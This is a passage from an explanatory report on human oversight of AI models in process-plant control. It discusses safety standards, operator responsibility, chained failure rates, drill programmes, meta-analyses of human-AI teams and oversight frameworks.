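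Regulators often treat functional-safety standards as good practice, although the standards are not themselves laws. IEC 61508 sets general rules for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts them to the process industries. Both require engineers to specify what a safety system must do and show how rarely it will fail, which is hard for a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into types that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, types that need additional methods, and types with no known adequate methods. It also sorts AI by role. A model may be part of a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one indirectly, or be isolated well enough to have no effect on one.

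The reactor model would probably count as having an indirect effect. It can't change the shutdown at 170 °C, but a bad setpoint could make that shutdown necessary more often. If engineers assumed one dangerous temperature rise every ten years and the model caused one every year, the same safety system would face ten times as many. Engineers should therefore review that assumption when they give a model more authority. ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its follow-up project, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements, guidance and examples.

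### The moral crumple zone

Law and guidance rely heavily on human oversight, but naming an overseer may do more to protect the company than the plant. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for something they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

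One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. They made mistakes, but blaming operator error hides the panel designers' role in the accident.

The same could happen at the steam header if management required a supervisor's approval before anyone started the standby boiler. Waiting for approval would make the response too late for two-thirds of warnings. After an upset, the log would record a correct alert and a late approval, but not that the approval rule had made a timely response impossible for most warnings.

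### How much the person contributes

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's share in what an automated system does. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has zero. In a simple case with one model and one operator, the formula is:

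Human share = *H*(action | model's output) ÷ *H*(action)

The human share is the entropy that remains in the final action once you know what the model recommended, divided by the total entropy of the final action. If the operator always follows the model, its output predicts the action perfectly and the human share is zero.

Suppose the reactor model recommends cutting the feed in half of all cases and holding it steady in the other half, and the operator departs from both kinds of advice equally often:

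| Operator follows the model | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% |

An approval button may therefore add very little human control. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility can be small even when the design gives them an important role, especially if the automation is much better at the task. In laboratory experiments they published in 2021, their model's predictions correlated strongly with both the measured share and people's own sense of responsibility. Participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on a larger share than was ideal.

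The measure shows how much influence an operator has, not how good the operator's judgement is. An operator who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. The measure is also an average, so it may understate the value of an operator who matters mainly in rare cases. An operator who rejects one recommendation in a hundred scores only 8 per cent, but that rejection might prevent a fire. A plant could use the measure to find approvals that have become automatic, but it would be a poor basis for dividing blame after an accident.

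### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

Elish's objection is a strong argument against nominal oversight, but it doesn't rule out naming a responsible person. Without an owner, a faulty model may stay in service because everyone expects somebody else to deal with it. Feeling accountable may also reduce errors, as Stein's review suggests, but only when people can act on what they notice. The person named therefore needs enough time, information and authority.

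Operators in real control rooms have lacked each of these. Those at Toledo had too little time during the flood of alarms, those at FirstEnergy didn't know their alarm software had stopped, and those at ENEOS seemed unsure of their authority to stop the AI.

A plant can check all three before it assigns a duty. For the steam header, noticing the alert, checking it and starting the boiler takes nine minutes, and a quarter of warnings give less time than that. In those cases, the operator should start the boiler without checking, and nobody should blame the operator if the start proves unnecessary. If a warning gives too little time even for that, whoever approved a design that depended on a human response is responsible. The approval record should name that person so that investigators don't consider only the operator named in the log.

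These conditions can also change after the model goes into service. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper on AI in US critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. If the plant removed the second operator from the night shift, nobody would be there to take over a steam alert left unacknowledged for two minutes. The escalation protocol would no longer work, even though the model and its threshold had not changed. A cut in the crew should therefore go through the same review as a new version of the model.

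## Testing whether the parts work together

A plant can test its model, train its crew and practise its fallback separately, and still fail to prevent an upset that the model correctly forecast. The crew prevents an upset only if every step from the forecast to the final action succeeds, so small chances of failure at each step add up.

### From forecast to averted upset

The steam header has 50 upsets a year. Suppose each step succeeds at the rate below, counting only the upsets that got through the previous step. The rates are illustrative, and a plant would have to measure its own.

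| Step | Success rate | Upsets left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model forecasts the upset | 90% | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| An operator notices the alert | 95% | 42.8 | 2.2 |
| The alert reaches the person who decides in time | 90% | 38.5 | 4.3 |
| The operator verifies it correctly | 85% | 32.7 | 5.8 |
| The action succeeds | 95% | 31.1 | 1.6 |

At these rates, the system averts only about 31 upsets, although no single rate looks alarming. Raising the model's sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent would bring the total to about 34, and even with a perfect forecast it would stay below 35. Raising escalation to 97 per cent and verification to 95 per cent instead would bring it to about 37.

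Improving the procedures averts more upsets here than improving the model, because the model is already good. If it caught only half of the upsets, the plant would avert about 17. The same improvements in escalation and verification would then avert three or four more, while raising the model's sensitivity to 90 per cent would avert almost 14 more.

When a step does badly, plant staff still have to find out why. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) has a method, IDHEAS-ECA, that breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. A steam alert might fail at verification because the operator misread the gauge, which is a failure of understanding, or because the radio message never reached the field operator, which is a failure of coordination. These failures need different remedies.

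### When failures occur together

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate comes from cases that passed the earlier steps. If the plant measures the steps in separate drills, the total depends on how often different steps fail on the same upset. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the overall failure rate equals that of the weakest step, and the plant averts 42 or 43 upsets. If they never overlap, the five failure rates add up to 45 per cent, and the plant averts 27 or 28.

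Failures probably overlap, because a busy shift makes several steps harder at once. Suppose half of the upsets come on busy shifts, when escalation succeeds 80 per cent of the time and verification 70 per cent, and that both always succeed on quiet shifts. The average success rates are still 90 and 85 per cent, and the yearly total of averted upsets barely changes, at about 32. But the crew averts 20 of the 25 upsets on quiet shifts and only 11 of the 25 on busy ones. A plant that drilled only on quiet shifts would greatly overestimate how many upsets its crew would avert on busy ones.

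Overlapping failures do more harm when one person is supposed to back up another. If the board operator and the second operator each miss 5 per cent of alerts independently, they will both miss the same alert only 0.25 per cent of the time. That rate will be higher if the same alarm flood or frozen screen distracts or misleads both.

Nuclear safety analysts often estimate this effect with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes its five levels of dependence, which run from zero to complete. At the "high" level, a person who normally fails with probability *p* fails with probability (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 after a colleague has failed. If *p* is 5 per cent for each operator, the second would miss 52.5 per cent of the alerts the first misses. Both would then miss 2.6 per cent of all alerts,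 ten times as many as if their errors were independent. A second operator with a separate screen and other work to do may therefore catch more of the first operator's misses than one sitting beside the first.

### How one safeguard can weaken another

The success rates also affect one another over weeks and months. Suppose the plant lowers the alert threshold, which raises sensitivity to 96 per cent but cuts specificity to 98 per cent. False alerts double to about 1,050 a year. If the extra load lowers the noticing rate to 90 per cent and the correct verification rate to 75 per cent, the plant will avert fewer than 28 upsets, down from 31, even though the model forecasts more of them.

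A model retrained on operators' overrides can learn their old habits. Suppose the model recommends the best reactor feed, 18 tonnes an hour, but operators are used to 20 and move each recommendation halfway toward 20. The plant then records a feed of 19. If the next version is trained to recommend the recorded feed, it will recommend 19 and operators will set 19.5. After three retrainings, the model will recommend 19.75. The overrides will be small by then, but the plant will have lost most of the improvement.

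The trust term in Liveline's scoring formula, which penalises departures from recorded settings, could have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues chose the formula's weights using operators' acceptance decisions at one factory and then kept those weights fixed, so those operators' preferences may have influenced which policies other factories received.

Averting upsets also gives crews less practice at handling them. If four crews share 50 upsets a year, each handles about 12. If the plant averts 31 of those, each crew will handle about five, and the remaining upsets will include the ones the model failed to forecast.

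Finally, an audit that penalizes operators for overriding the model will discourage overrides, including justified ones. Pressure not to override can also come from elsewhere in the company. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

| Interaction | Early sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold overloads the crew | Checks get shorter, and fewer alerts have a gauge reading recorded | Restore the threshold until the model is more specific or the check is easier |
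| Overrides teach the model old habits | Recommendations move towards the old settings, but energy use or quality stops improving | Train on audited results, and leave needless overrides out of the data |
| Good performance reduces practice | Crews respond more slowly in drills without the model | Schedule more practice, starting with the crews that have handled the fewest upsets |
| The audit discourages overrides | Overrides fall soon after a critical report, and nobody selects "not sure" as a reason | Remove names, and count wrong acceptances as well as needless overrides |

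A falling override rate could be a sign of any of the last three problems or of a better model. To tell these apart, the plant has to know how often operators reject wrong advice, which it can measure by planting errors in drills.

### A test programme

The plant can start by replaying past incidents, which puts nobody at risk. Trainers take about 20 recorded upsets that were not in the model's training data, mix them with uneventful periods, and play them on the normal screens at normal speed. The crew notices, escalates and verifies each alert as it would on shift. The crew's actions can't change the recording, so a replay tests the steps only up to the decision.

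Testing the action needs a simulator, which also lets trainers break parts of the arrangement:

| Drill | What the trainers do | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Give the reactor model a false cooling-water reading | Take an independent reading and reject the feed cut |
| Missing forecast | Simulate a falling steam pressure without an alert | Respond to the ordinary low-pressure alarm |
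| Dead dashboard | Freeze the screen on its last normal forecast | Notice within 20 minutes and switch to gauges and alarms |
| Absent supervisor | Have the supervisor ignore every call during a steam alert | Start the standby boiler by minute 9 without waiting |

After the crew has passed each drill separately, trainers should combine them. An operator may cope with a frozen screen by calling the supervisor, and with an absent supervisor by relying on the screen, so only a drill with both failures would reveal that the operator has no fallback when they happen together.

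The steam drills already have a pass mark, the protocol's deadline of minute 9. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call such a deadline the "last time to decide". Recording the time left also shows how comfortably a crew passed. A crew that always starts the boiler at minute 8 passes, but one slow radio call would make it late.

Staff then need to test the fallback on the live plant, since a simulator may not reproduce a sticking valve or a badly configured controller. They can choose a weekday morning when the plant is running steadily and agree on a temperature at which they will abandon the test. They can then switch the model off without telling the board operator exactly when, and run on the fallback for several hours. The supervisor has to know the time in advance.

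Planned model changes are further chances to test the fallback. Liveline's PID fallback has taken over during such changes, and also in an early installation where the policy's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with. If a plant records every handover, its staff will gradually learn how the fallback behaves in different conditions.

The first full review could come after six months. In that time, the plant would have about 25 upsets without the model, or nine or ten if the model is averting 31 a year. A count of 15 or fewer would be good evidence that the arrangement works, because a count that low would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if the arrangement had no effect.

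The plant can't tell from the upset count whether a better procedure has raised the number averted from 31 to 37. At these rates, it would need about six years of records from before the change and six from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers therefore also have to examine each step, and repeat some of the original drills to see whether the crews have become slower.

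### Measures for the whole

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets averted | Expected upsets minus actual ones, adjusted for changes to the plant | A quiet period looks like success |
| Needless interventions | Actions taken when independent evidence showed a normal process | Prevented upsets can look like needless actions |
| Time to a safe state | From the first sign of trouble until an independent gauge reads normal | A good average hides the slowest cases |
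| Wrong advice caught | Share of planted errors that operators reject | Rejecting everything gives a perfect score |

A plant shouldn't combine these into one score. A crew that started the boiler after every alert would do well on upsets averted but make about 525 needless starts a year, while a crew that never started it would make none.

Targets should also be absolute. In the formaldehyde-plant simulator, Amazu and colleagues rated participants "poor" on the first two faults if they recovered more slowly than the median. This scale can be used to compare groups, but about half of the participants will be rated poor even if everyone recovers safely. Their other scale, which classifies what happened to the plant, is more useful.

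Response times can also be ambiguous. For the third fault, the cooling system needed a repair in the field, and the control room operator only had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The "response time" recorded for this fault was how long the operator managed to do so, which made a longer time better.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Outperforming an unaided crew is a less demanding test than outperforming both the crew alone and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined both comparisons across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation so that results from different tasks can be compared.

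People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended strongly on which was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The AI alone was 73 per cent accurate in both. People scored 81 per cent alone at classifying birds and 90 per cent with the AI. They scored 55 per cent alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

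The average loss may not be stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the same analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger update, found a loss again. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

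The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis may be more relevant to the steam model. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the averages can't predict what will happen in one control room.

The steam header can fall on either side of the line. The table compares the yearly gain when the model starts the boiler after every alert with the gain when operators check first. It uses the chain's success rates and the earlier prices, and assumes that operators reject every false alert they check:

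| | Model alone | Operators check first |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | $3.1 million | $2.9 million |
| Forecast raised to 99% | $3.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Escalation raised to 97% and verification to 95% | $3.1 million | $3.6 million |

At the original rates, the operators and model together do slightly worse than the model alone, as in the average experiment. A better model widens the gap because the operators still lose the same share of correct alerts. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves. With better procedures, the operators and model together do better than the model alone.

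A plant would need more than this comparison to justify removing the operators. Letting the model act alone is acceptable only if an unnecessary boiler start is safe. Most experiments also count errors without weighing their severity. In the audit of 200 recommendations, the operators made more errors than the model would have made alone, but they halved the cost.

Some of the losses may come from how researchers run the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the person or the model alone with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and fall short without it (*g* = −0.17), although neither estimate clearly differed from zero.

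Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations, studies without feedback showed a clear loss (*g* = −0.31), while those with feedback showed a possible gain (*g* = 0.30). None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain this result. Still, feedback is easy to give in a drill, because trainers can tell the crew straight after each case whether the advice was right and which reading would have shown it.

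Dividing the work may help too. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results against both comparisons, but it may not have caused them. The steam protocol already divides the work to some extent, because operators check when there is time and otherwise start the boiler without checking.

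People and a language model can do clearly better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 paper, people managed stock over repeated rounds with advice from a conventional algorithm and a language model. They scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives: the language model using the algorithm without a person, and people advised by the algorithm alone.

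Believing that a teammate is an AI can also affect how a team performs. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member performed worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The gap grew as the task became harder. If a control room performs poorly after adopting a model, the cause may therefore be teamwork rather than the model's advice.

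The formaldehyde simulator study is closer to plant work, but it didn't test the AI acting alone, so it can't show whether operators and AI together did better than either alone. Compared with prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, AI advice was associated with better outcomes for the nitrogen fault, but it made no significant difference when many alarms sounded at once.

### Two frameworks for oversight

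Two recent frameworks describe how to supervise an arrangement like this as a whole. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a repeated process in which people at three levels monitor the AI, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. For the reactor, the board operator would oversee individual recommendations, the model owner would watch for drift and retrain the model, and a compliance officer would check that the plant meets its legal and contractual duties.

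The framework covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they can intervene and have a workable way to do so. Its template puts these questions into a form, which Gaube and colleagues filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A plant could use the form before installation to check for the same weakness between a shift supervisor and a model owner.

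In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) treats people, AI and the organisation together as a single process to be controlled, as in control engineering. The sensor readings are measures of their behaviour, including how much people rely on the AI, how often they override it and how heavy their mental workload is. When a measure crosses its limit, managers make the smallest change that brings it back within the limit, such as requiring more human review or restoring an earlier version of the model.

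This approach could catch a gradual change that nobody would notice on a single shift, but a limit on reliance can flag the wrong crew. If 50 of the reactor model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a crew that judges every one correctly accepts 95 per cent, and a 90 per cent limit would flag it. The same limit would pass a crew that accepted 85 per cent at random, including about 42 of the wrong ones.

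Another of Basir's measures is the share of decisions that receive meaningful human review, for which he gives an illustrative minimum of 80 per cent. A cooling system that chooses new settings 288 times a day would need about 230 reviews a day, which would defeat the purpose of closed-loop mode. A plant would have to choose separate limits for each level of authority and adjust the reliance measure for how often the model is right.

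Together, the template could establish who must be able to do what, and the control loop could check whether they still do it months later. However, Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as a reduction in harm, which filling in four templates can't measure. Basir illustrates the control loop with hypothetical cases and leaves implementation and evaluation to future work. No trial has tested either framework in a process plant, and no comparison shows that plants using either one avert more upsets or catch more wrong advice than plants that don't.
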